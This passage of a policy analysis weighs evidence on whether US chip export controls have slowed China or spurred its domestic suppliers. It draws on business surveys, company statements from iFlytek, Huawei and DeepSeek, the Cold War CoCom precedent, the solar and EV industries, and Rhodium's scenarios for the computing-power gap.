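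The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed 549 companies for its 2026 report, according to Particle.news' *EU Firms' Confidence in China Shows Tentative Rebound*. Of these, 47% named private Chinese competitors as a main challenge, Huld reports in *European Business in China*. The chamber also found that export controls had affected 32% of respondents or their supply chains, and Park, in *European Firms Find China Easier to Operate in, Says Survey*, specifies that these were Chinese controls.

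| Survey | Responses | Respondents | Finding closest to substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | 31 (probably 11 on this question) | Business Council members | 82% have licences pending for items with comparable non-US products |
| CSIS | 31 | US technology exporters, mostly in chips | 88% have foreign competitors with comparable products |
| Sullivan | 175 (72 on this question) | Business Council members | 61% of affected companies lost sales to Chinese competitors |
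| AmCham China | 368 | American Chamber members | None: it asked about costs and supply chains |
| Huld | 549 | European companies in China | 47% name private Chinese competitors as a challenge, whatever the cause |

Surveys that focused more closely on export licensing drew responses from fewer companies, and a larger share of those companies reported a rival. One would expect this if the companies with the most to complain about were the most likely to respond.

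### Where the rivals came from

None of these surveys included a question about whether the controls had created the rivals. If a Chinese company already sold a comparable product when an American exporter applied for a licence, a delay in granting that licence can't be the reason the product exists. The product could instead have come from earlier controls, Chinese subsidies or the company's own research. A sale the company wins because of the delay may still help it improve, so a control can strengthen an existing rival.

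In Sullivan's survey, the council came closest to asking about causes when it asked how Chinese industrial policy had harmed companies. Of the 51 that answered, 73% said the policy had increased competition from Chinese companies that were not previously competitive. Of the 79 that described difficulties selling to the Chinese state, 44% had encountered unpublished directives or secret documents requiring Chinese products. The council did not ask whether export controls had produced new competitors, so the survey does not show which cause mattered more. Many members evidently believe that Beijing's policies created rivals, and a company can lose an order to one of those rivals because Washington delayed its licence.

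European experience also suggests that Chinese policy matters. In the EU chamber's survey, 74% of IT and telecoms companies said business had become harder, which Huld attributes to strict localisation requirements. Machinery and medical device companies were the most likely to name competition from private Chinese companies as a challenge, at 76%. In the *China Special Survey* (2026) by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), 88% of companies with investments in China felt growing pressure from Chinese competitors, as did 38% of German companies with no business dealings with China. Most of these companies do not make advanced chips or chipmaking tools, so US chip controls cannot be the only reason Chinese competitors are growing.

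### iFlytek's move away from Nvidia

The US added iFlytek, a voice-recognition and AI company in Hefei, to its Entity List in October 2019. According to *Beijing Bytes Back* (Tostevin, 2025), iFlytek would have been happy to train its large language model on Nvidia chips and began working on alternatives only after the listing. "We overcame that difficulty," the company's Chen Cheng told foreign reporters.

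This is strong testimony for the incentive effect at one company. iFlytek preferred the American product, lost access to it and became a customer with demanding needs for Huawei's Ascend processors. iFlytek's founder, Liu Qingfeng, said that Huawei had sent three of its co-chairmen to iFlytek to work on the problem (Li 2023, *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*). The listing came three years before the broad rules of October 2022, so a restriction on a named company caused the switch.

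However, iFlytek's claims about the replacement have varied widely. In August 2023 Liu said Huawei's processor had reached the level of Nvidia's A100. In 2025 he said the Ascend 910B's training efficiency had been 25% of the A800's at the end of 2024 and had since risen to 73%, according to Jiang in *Tech war*. The A800 is a slowed-down A100, so Huawei's chip should have beaten it if the 2023 claim had applied to training. Liu may have meant the chip's raw speed in 2023 and its speed in real training jobs in 2025, which also depends on software and on how well thousands of chips work together.

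A Huawei executive gave another estimate in TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive*, putting the efficiency of the Ascend cluster iFlytek used at 0.8 to 1.2 times that of the A100. He also said about half of China's large models had adopted Ascend. But Liu said in March 2025 that every publicly downloadable large model except his own company's had been trained on Nvidia chips. Both men were promoting their own companies, but their statements could both be partly true if some developers trained their models on Nvidia chips and then adapted them to run on Huawei's.

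iFlytek stood to gain from Liu's other requests. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that, as a deputy to China's national legislature, he called for special funding for companies that train large models on domestic chips and wanted state-owned enterprises to give priority to models developed on such chips. He said iFlytek was the only company with a publicly downloadable model of that kind. By October 2026, iFlytek was also marketing its combination of Chinese models and Chinese computing power abroad as a "second option" for AI developers, according to *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (China Daily, 2026). Tostevin heard Chen's account on a press trip organised by China's Foreign Ministry.

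The company has nevertheless kept releasing models. Spark-X2.6, released in October 2026, has 293 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 30 billion of them at a time. iFlytek runs it on a cluster of 10,000 domestic processors, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026). The cluster is good evidence that iFlytek can serve users without Nvidia, though running a finished model is easier than training one.

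### Huawei's account

Huawei's executives have made the broadest claims that the controls helped China. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company's chairman, Xu Zhijun, credited US restrictions with enabling China's semiconductor supply chain to grow. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that Huawei's engineers developed hundreds of chips under the restrictions. Xu has more direct knowledge of why Huawei changed its own suppliers than of why hundreds of other companies entered the industry. The state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, also predates the restrictions on Huawei.

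At a sales event for Huawei's cloud business in August 2025, Huawei board member Tao Jingwen said that hardware companies such as Huawei should be able to largely overcome the limits that US restrictions put on China's computing power. The next day Zhang Ping'an, who heads the cloud business, said Huawei makes up for weaker chips by trading "space, bandwidth, and energy for computing power", according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. For example, it links 384 Ascend processors into one system. Customers can get the same computing power this way, but they need more processors and floor space and pay more for electricity.

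Even if true, Huawei's claims that its products contain no American parts don't cover the foreign machines used to make its chips. In September 2026 it said its new phone chip contained no American-made components, according to Amir's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (2026). It had already declared its phones free of American parts in 2019. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that China still relied on DUV lithography and that EUV machines remained essential for advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

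Xu and the American exporters agree that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers, but both want Washington to conclude that the controls do not work, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Sullivan recommends easing the controls where comparable foreign products exist, the condition that Zheng's 82% figure refers to. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025, similarly argued that year that China would develop its own alternatives if Nvidia were absent.

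Chinese companies have an incentive to disclose risks in listing prospectuses, because investors may sue if they hide them. Chip companies' disclosures about the US rules are therefore good evidence that they saw the controls as a serious business risk. Shen and Xue found that many applications included plans to use Chinese suppliers, but these plans are weaker evidence because applicants wrote them for officials who favour import substitution.

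### What switching cost

Statements about the difficulties of switching deserve more weight than claims of success, because admitting difficulties makes a company look less capable. Liu said that using Chinese chips added about three months to the development of an AI model, mainly because iFlytek needed more computing resources. At 73% of the A800's efficiency, a job needs about 37% more processor time (1 ÷ 0.73), and at 25% it needs four times as much. He also admitted that the software for Chinese chips was weak and incomplete. In July 2026 an iFlytek vice-president, Wu Junhua, said domestic computing was still some distance behind the best foreign systems, according to 中金在线's *从自主可控底座到高价值场景，科大讯飞跑通AI价值飞轮* (2026). However, these admissions also supported Liu's case for state funding, so they were not wholly against iFlytek's interest.

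DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has described a larger gap. In a leaked call with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports a similar ratio from the same call: training a model as large as today's biggest would take around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Liang was speaking privately, so he had less reason to flatter Huawei or Beijing. But he was planning a large expansion of DeepSeek's computing capacity, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

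On 6 December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai AI company MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that he called limited computing power the biggest constraint on building it. MiniMax responded by redesigning the model so that only about 0.2% of the data enters its calculations, and Yan said its overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. The shortage made the model weaker than he wanted, but it also gave MiniMax a strong incentive to use scarce chips better. Yan did not say how much of the shortage came from US controls.

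## What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so estimates of their effect rely on economic theory, comparisons with other periods and industries, and what happened when Washington relaxed some rules. This evidence suggests that without the controls, Chinese toolmakers would still have grown, though probably more slowly, and China would have had more advanced computing power.

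### How a foreign ban can help a domestic supplier

In economics, an "infant industry" is one that can't yet match its foreign rivals but might if it had enough customers to learn from. Governments usually protect such industries with tariffs or import bans. US export controls give Chinese toolmakers similar protection, but because Washington imposes the controls, Chinese fabs can't lobby Beijing for an exemption.

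Without the export controls, a fab has little reason to be the first to try a Chinese etching tool, because it would pay for the spoiled wafers while its competitors would also benefit from any improvements to the tool. A fab that can no longer buy an American tool tries a Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker earns money from the sale and learns where its machine fails, then builds a better version that more fabs are willing to try.

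For decades, Beijing had pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results. CSIS's study of China's localisation drive argues that the controls' most important effect was to align customers' demand with what Chinese suppliers planned to make. Koren, Kennedy and colleagues similarly conclude in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* that the controls won over Chinese organisations that had been less committed to replacing US technology.

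The incentive effect can help a supplier while the deprivation effect harms its customer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Chinese toolmaker would sell 40 machines in its first four years without the controls and 160 with them. In many industries, unit costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If they fall by 20%, the toolmaker's two extra doublings reduce its unit cost to 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of what it would have been without the controls. Meanwhile, the yield of a chipmaker that has to use these machines falls from 80% to 50%.

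| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Machines sold in four years | 40 | 160 |
| Cost of the latest machine | 100 | 64 |
| Chipmaker's yield | 80% | 50% |
| Good chips out of every 1,000 made | 800 | 500 |

The toolmaker sells four times as many machines, but the chipmaker gets 37.5% fewer good chips. If the chipmaker's other costs stay the same, each good chip costs at least 60% more to make.

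Whether the country gains depends on how long one waits. If the yield rises by five percentage points a year and returns to 80% in the seventh year, the chipmaker will by then have lost about 1.3 years of normal output. If cheaper domestic tools then allow it to make 10% more chips than it would have made with foreign ones, it needs another 13 years to make up the loss, or between six and seven years if they allow 20% more. The example also assumes that foreign chipmakers don't improve during those years, though in reality they would.

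Two Chinese memory makers hit by US controls now appear set to expand. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after Washington put it on the Entity List in 2018, according to McGuire's testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), Triolo named it among the Chinese memory makers about to increase production. YMTC has worked without American tools since 2022. Earlier US controls reversed some of China's progress in flash memory, YMTC's main business, but the company now also plans to start making DRAM.

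The controls can also hurt Chinese toolmakers by limiting what they can buy. Before October 2022, American companies could generally sell them critical components and expert advice, but the rules then cut off much of that help. For example, a toolmaker that can't buy a foreign pump or power supply may gain customers but have a worse machine to sell.

Dallas warns in *Rethinking Export Controls* that a chokepoint may be a "mirage" if the target can redesign its product or reach the same goal another way. Huawei, for example, built its 5G base stations with 28 nm chips after losing access to 7 nm ones. Its position in telecoms recovered even though no Chinese company had replaced the foreign technology the US withheld. Rising Chinese sales of a final product are therefore weak evidence that a chokepoint in its supply chain has eased.

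### Whether Chinese toolmakers would have grown anyway

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of CSIS, makes the most detailed argument that Chinese toolmakers would have advanced without the controls. It points out that the technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in September 2015, already set targets for chipmaking tools. China was to supply half of its own equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% of its equipment for 20–14 nm processes by 2025. Chinese toolmakers' 35% share of their home market in 2025 doesn't show that they met the 2025 target, because that share covers equipment of all kinds.

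Allen also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very quickly from 2015, both before and after the United States began its controls, and its growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. If the controls had simply set off a boom, the growth rate should have risen.

Allen suggests that the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese buyers and officials while leaving Chinese toolmakers free to buy American parts and advice. He suggests the rules of 2022 and 2023 then added little motivation, because buyers and officials were already strongly motivated, and cut off much of the foreign help. Another possibility is that Chinese fabs bought so many foreign machines in anticipation of new rules that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. Allen says the data can't show which explanation is right. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies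 get bigger, regardless of government policy.

YMTC is the clearest example of the first explanation. In 2019 the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to removing American technology from its production, and it formed partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers. No significant US export control applied to YMTC at the time. It was reacting to what had happened to ZTE and to what Washington might do next. Studies that measure the effect of the controls from October 2022 would place this work in the "before" period, although US policy caused it.

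Triolo gives the best reply to the argument that self-reliance was already Chinese policy. He believes that without the controls, leading Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools because they had to compete with foreign chipmakers. He expects every new Chinese fab to be able to operate with 50% domestic tools by 2028, even without government support, and says this would have been inconceivable in 2022. On his account, Beijing already had targets and money before then, but Chinese toolmakers lacked customers. His forecast has yet to come true, and because government support existed throughout, it is hard to test whether the fabs could have managed without it.

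The House committee cited estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, or by about a third each year. A rough projection at that rate gives a share of about 25% in 2025, ten points below the actual figure of 35%.

The controls' effect could be smaller or larger than those ten points. Beijing's requirement that new fabs use domestic equipment probably accounts for some of them, which would make the effect smaller. But fear after the ZTE ban had already contributed to the growth between 2020 and 2023, which would make it larger. The estimates for different years also come from different sources, and even for 2023 they range from 9.6% to 15%. The calculation mainly shows that a large increase was likely on existing trends and that something accelerated it.

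### The Cold War controls on the Soviet Union

The United States has used export controls before. From 1949 to 1994, it worked with most of its NATO allies and Japan through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, including computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machines.

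Analysts still disagree about how much difference CoCom made. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the economist Philip Hanson concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. In 1978, the Pentagon official in charge of the controls estimated that the electronics controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut it to four to six years by the mid-1980s. The two estimates may cover different products, but the difference between them suggests that even officials with secret intelligence could not measure the lead well, let alone how much of it was due to the controls.

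The Soviet Union had a strong incentive to replace the technology it couldn't buy, and about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology by the early 1980s. It still failed to build a competitive chip industry. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and trying new technology put those quotas at risk. They had few competing suppliers and no consumers demanding better products. Western companies had moved on to newer technology by the time Soviet engineers finished copying a Western factory.

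Being cut off therefore produces an incentive effect only when suppliers can respond and customers push them to improve. In the invented example, the Soviet toolmaker would have sold its 160 machines but learned little from them, because it had no competitors and its customers had no alternative.

China meets both of these conditions, and this is where the comparison with the Soviet Union is weakest. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese companies are much better placed to adapt than Soviet ones were, because they compete abroad and are used to absorbing foreign technology. They also suggest that the controls may be improving China's technological capability, citing mainly Huawei's 2023 phone with a 7 nm chip and DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. These examples show that China progressed under the controls, but not that it progressed faster than it would have with unlimited access to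 TSMC and Nvidia, which would have to be true for the controls to have improved its capability.

The comparison holds better for enforcement. CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, and companies sometimes ignored the rules. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers similarly sold to companies that American firms could no longer freely supply, although those sales were largely legal.

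Trade makes today's controls harder to maintain than CoCom's were. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the most important chipmaking tools come from far fewer companies than most of the goods on CoCom's lists did.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that hardware almost entirely determined computing power during the Cold War, whereas AI progress now depends on more than chips. MiniMax's efficiency gains fit that view. But efficient software also makes good chips more useful, so American companies with more chips can gain from the same techniques.

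After CoCom's early years, Washington tried for decades to keep China two chip generations behind, without success, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Chips improved so quickly that the limits were soon out of date, and China could use older chips for many military purposes. CEPA believes the effort encouraged China to invest in its own industry. It also describes how American officials were so slow to approve exports of imaging satellites that foreign producers built competing ones. That case supports the critics of controls, but those producers were in countries that Washington was not trying to hold back, and small satellites are much easier to build than lithography machines.

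### Solar panels and electric cars

China also came to dominate industries in which the United States withheld very little. The United States placed no export controls on equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now leads the world in producing both the cells and the equipment. It accounts for about 80% of solar cell exports. The comparison with chips is unusually close because the Chinese toolmaker Naura sells equipment for making both. Access to Australian research and Californian venture capital also helped Chinese solar companies catch up.

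The electric car industry is similar. Tesla began a major push to manufacture in China in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers such as the battery maker CATL. By 2024, more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory came from China, according to a state-run newspaper that Allen quotes, and over 60 of the suppliers had joined Tesla's global supply chain. They now supply its Chinese competitors too. The New York Times reported that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to rival companies.

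Allen concludes from these cases only that the absence of export controls clearly did not prevent China's rise in either industry. He doesn't claim that controls would have stopped it. His conclusion counts against the argument that Chinese companies will remain dependent on foreign suppliers as long as those suppliers can sell to them. Something similar was happening in chips before October 2022, as foreign toolmakers trained Chinese engineers, helped plan factories and, according to industry sources, sometimes did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients.

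How far this applies to chipmaking tools depends on how hard they are to copy. McGuire calls them the most complicated machines ever made. He estimates that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a process that dates from 2004. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and hits droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second. Solar manufacturing equipment is much simpler, and a slightly worse solar panel still sells at a lower price, whereas a chip with a few misaligned wires may not work at all.

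Allen agrees that complexity is the biggest difference between the two industries. He cites a September 2024 analysis in which Bernstein expected China to beat its 2015 targets in chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss them in equipment and materials. In his reading, the difficulty of each market predicted China's progress better than the severity of US controls did.

The solar and car industries suggest that China would have replaced the easier foreign tools, such as furnaces and cleaning machines for older chips, even without the controls, but they are a poor guide to lithography. In those industries, Chinese suppliers and their customers grew together, whereas under the chip controls many suppliers gained while their customers lost access to better machines.

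### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

If the controls alone had pushed China towards self-reliance, easing them should have weakened that push. Washington began allowing some chip sales again in 2025, which provides a partial test.

After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025, Chinese officials and state media still warned companies against relying on American chips, according to *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. When Washington allowed sales of the H200 too, Beijing was reportedly planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips that companies could import. A cap would protect domestic suppliers, as US controls had been doing, so Beijing was apparently prepared to provide that protection itself.

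Design software is an even clearer case because the restriction lasted only weeks. Koren and colleagues report that when Washington cut off exports of this software in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese developers, and that its urgency continued after Washington lifted the ban. A few weeks without new software could hardly have set Chinese chip design back much, so there was almost no deprivation effect, while the incentive effect lasted. But Koren and colleagues don't say how much money Beijing moved, and Beijing was already supporting Chinese design software before the ban.

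Chinese companies responded differently from their government and kept buying Nvidia's accelerators in large numbers in the first half of 2026. A company can buy American chips while preparing to do without them. Suppose an American chip saves a company $10 million a year compared with a Chinese one, but a sudden ban would cost it $100 million. Relying on the American chip makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of a ban in any year is below 10%. If it could avoid most of the damage by spending $3 million a year on adapting its software to Chinese chips, it may make sense to buy the American chip and adapt the software as well.

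Repeated policy changes make buyers think a ban is more likely. Within a year, Washington reversed itself on the H20 chip, design software and the Affiliates Rule, so Chinese companies have learned that they may later lose a licence they receive now. Companies trading with the Soviet Union complained of similar "light switch" diplomacy in the 1970s and 1980s.

The test is limited because a China that had just regained access to some American chips was different from one that had never lost it. Its companies remembered the ban, and the suppliers that grew under the controls kept their factories, engineers and customers when the controls eased. In the invented example, the toolmaker that has made 160 machines can still make them at the lower cost. Washington also relaxed its rules only on some chips and on design software, not on the most advanced chipmaking tools, so the episode offers little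 evidence of how fabs would behave if they could buy whatever they wanted.

The evidence suggests that the controls' effect on China's incentives is hard to reverse. Allen argued in 2024 that no change in US policy would persuade China to give up its efforts to remove American equipment. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, observes that the debate in China is about how well Chinese policies promote self-reliance, not whether the United States can slow China down. If so, loosening the controls would affect how fast China can build computing capacity more than whether it develops its own suppliers.

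### The case that the controls have backfired

Critics of the controls generally accept that they hurt China at first. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026), the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) acknowledges that the controls delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to accept worse technology. He argues that this is the wrong measure of success, because the controls were meant to preserve America's technological lead and a policy fails if it creates a stronger competitor in the long run. ITIF's supporters include corporations, though he doesn't say which of them sell to China.

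His first main premise is that companies won't build large businesses on technology they may lose under the next regulation, so uncertainty pushes them to domestic suppliers. YMTC's campaign and the design software case both support this. His second is that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research, and that each customer they lose helps finance a rival.

CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* shares the second concern, that lost market share could eventually undermine American companies' competitiveness. But sales figures don't yet show this for toolmakers. Allen found that Chinese revenue at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. He also expects that when China can't buy advanced tools, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy them instead, because world demand for chips determines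 how many tools the industry needs. Toolmakers did lose some sales despite this rapid growth. They told CSIS that their Chinese sales would have grown significantly faster if Chinese fabs had not been designing out American equipment. The evidence of harm is stronger for Nvidia, which lost most of its share of the Chinese market.

Clague, writing for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, adds that American companies face less competition when they can't sell in China, which may reduce their drive to innovate. Clague also argues that Washington gave up the bargaining power it might have had if China had become more dependent on American technology. A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* makes the same point and calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound".

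The problem with the argument about bargaining power is that using a country's dependence as leverage gives that country a reason to end it. Washington restricted design software in 2025 partly to obtain rare earths, and it got them, but Beijing responded by paying for Chinese alternatives to the software. Such leverage may work only once or twice, whether a government calls it national security or trade policy. Clague also concedes that the United States has probably gone too far with the controls to reverse course, so his argument is more useful for judging the original decision than for deciding what to do now.

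Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, takes a position between the two camps. He thinks controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and he wants Washington to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. An earlier CSIS study, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, supports his doubts with the example of Huawei, which recovered after seeming to be in irreversible decline after 2019. A delay is worth more if the United States uses the time well, so Wessner's assessment depends partly on American policies unrelated to China.

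### The case for stronger controls

Defenders of the controls point out that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2018. FDD cites the 2014 state chip fund and several five-year plans, and concludes that the controls did not start China's drive but made it harder to complete. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the controls created the drive, but a weaker one to Triolo, who accepts that the plans existed and says the controls supplied the customers that had been missing.

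Allen argues that if the United States began selling nuclear submarines to China without restriction, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. Hardly anyone would expect the sales to preserve America's lead. This thought experiment describes Beijing's motives well, but it describes those of Chinese fabs badly. A navy is a single buyer that wants independence from foreigners, whereas the fabs are commercial companies that want high yields, and many of them spent years avoiding domestic tools.

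McGuire, who helped to develop US export control policy in government, offers evidence that the controls have held China back. In 2019 Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind the leaders in advanced logic chips. By late 2025 they were three behind, or five counting only the processes they could use without capacity constraints. This comparison does not quite show what would have happened without the controls, because a lagging industry might also fall further behind as each new generation gets harder. But the controls offer a clear explanation for the wider gap, since China lost access to EUV machines in 2019 while its rivals kept it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) agrees in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that controls on tools have significantly limited China's chip production.

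McGuire also estimated that China's best AI chip had 20% of the processing power of America's best, and that the figure would fall to 4% by the end of 2027 if Huawei and Nvidia kept to their published plans. The figure could fall even if Huawei and its suppliers were doing better than ever, because it also depends on how fast Nvidia improves. If Huawei's best chip doubled in power while Nvidia's became ten times as powerful, the figure would fall from 20% to 4%.

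This camp sees gaps in the rules as the main problem. McGuire wants Washington to ban exports to China of all tools that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use, and to stop foreign engineers from servicing controlled machines there. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. Allen argues that half-measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, including the push for substitutes, and few of the benefits.

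The best reply to the case for wider controls is that they would give more Chinese suppliers a protected market. Fabs making 28 nm chips also use 300 mm wafers, and Chinese tools are already fairly good at that level. A ban would hurt these fabs for a few years and then leave Chinese toolmakers with most of the fabs' business. Wider controls are also harder to enforce. Lind and Mastanduno found that CoCom's lists grew over time, that allies became less willing to apply them, and that today's controls have begun to grow in the same way.

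Castro and FDD also disagree about whether China is short of computing power. Castro says that China has an enormous amount, much of it unused. FDD says that a shortage is what limits Chinese AI developers, and MiniMax's founder said the same of his own company in December 2026. Both may be right if the unused capacity is mostly older chips or small, scattered data centres, which are of little use for training a large model.

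The loosening of 2025 and 2026 has persuaded few supporters of strict controls. Bresnick (2026) fears in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Washington is sacrificing its long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

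### Two futures for the computing gap

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group study by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds dated 2 December 2026, estimates computing power under two US policy scenarios. It compares the amount installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

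Strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. Under the deal-making approach the lead would peak at 7 times that year. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself:

| US lead in computing power, 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |
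| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy had no influence on Chinese chip production, strict enforcement would leave the United States further ahead in either column. The critics argue that it does have an influence. If they are entirely right, Chinese production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under deals, and the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under both policies. By this measure, the incentive effect would have cancelled out the deprivation effect by 2030, after several years in which the United States had a larger lead.

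Under strict enforcement, China would own most of its computing power and have a larger industry to expand from after 2030. Under the deals, it would rent much more of its computing power from American companies, and Washington could cut off that access. These model results rest on guesses about Chinese factories, so the exact multiples deserve little confidence. The comparison still shows how large the incentive effect would have to be for the critics' argument to hold on computing power alone.

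Goujon and Reynolds think a muddled path between the two is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. That could combine the disadvantages of both, since Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance while Chinese companies went on using American chips.

They also note that the value of a temporary lead depends on how quickly AI's effects arrive, which is disputed. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and full automation of that work may be near. If that automation gives the leading country a decisive advantage, a 12-fold lead in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens to Chinese toolmakers in the 2030s. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls take this view. If the effects arrive gradually, as Jensen Huang expects, a few years' delay is worth much less and the growth of Chinese suppliers matters more.
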